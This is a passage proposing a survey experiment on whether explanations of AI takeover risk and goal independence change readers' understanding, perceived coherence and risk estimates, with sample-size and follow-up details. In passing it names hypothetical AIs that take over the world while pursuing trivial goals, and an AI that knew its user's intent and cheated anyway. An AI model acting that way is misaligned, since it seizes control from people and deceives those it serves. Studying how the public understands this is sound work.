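- **Perceived coherence.** Could a machine be clever enough to take over the world and still want only to count sand, or does that contradict itself?
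- **Estimated risk.** How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next hundred years?

Readers' understanding of the text, their view of whether the scenario is coherent, and their estimate of the risk need separate scores, because an explanation can succeed at one and fail at another. A moral realist may understand the text perfectly and still think the scenario is incoherent. Someone else may come to see it as coherent but still think the risk is low because she believes nobody will ever build such a machine. If a text raised people's estimates of the risk without improving their understanding, it probably frightened them more than it informed them. Each score should be based on several questions, because the answer to any single one is partly noise.

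The researchers wouldn't need to ask for these ratings beforehand, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. Nyhan and Reifler avoided early ratings because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given.

The study would have to be large. Suppose participants rate coherence on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 points. By the usual standard, they need about 390 people in each group. Three versions with three groups each make nine groups, or roughly 3,500 people. If a third of the participants don't come back for a second survey, the researchers need to start with about 5,300.

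Each further group would add nearly 600 people, but two would be worth the money. In one, people who hold the comprehension version of the objection would read about the literal-minded genie. If they found the scenario less coherent than the control group did, the explanation would have backfired. The other group would read the best available defence of the objection. If that text changed people's views as much as the explanations of goal independence did, campaigners on both sides would have less reason to treat changing people's minds as evidence that they are right.

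A month later, participants would answer the same questions again. The researchers should also ask them to explain, in their own words and without looking back at the text, why a superintelligence might do something terrible, because a rating can stay the same while the reason behind it changes. For example, someone who read about an AI that knew what its user wanted and cheated anyway may remember an AI that didn't understand the question.
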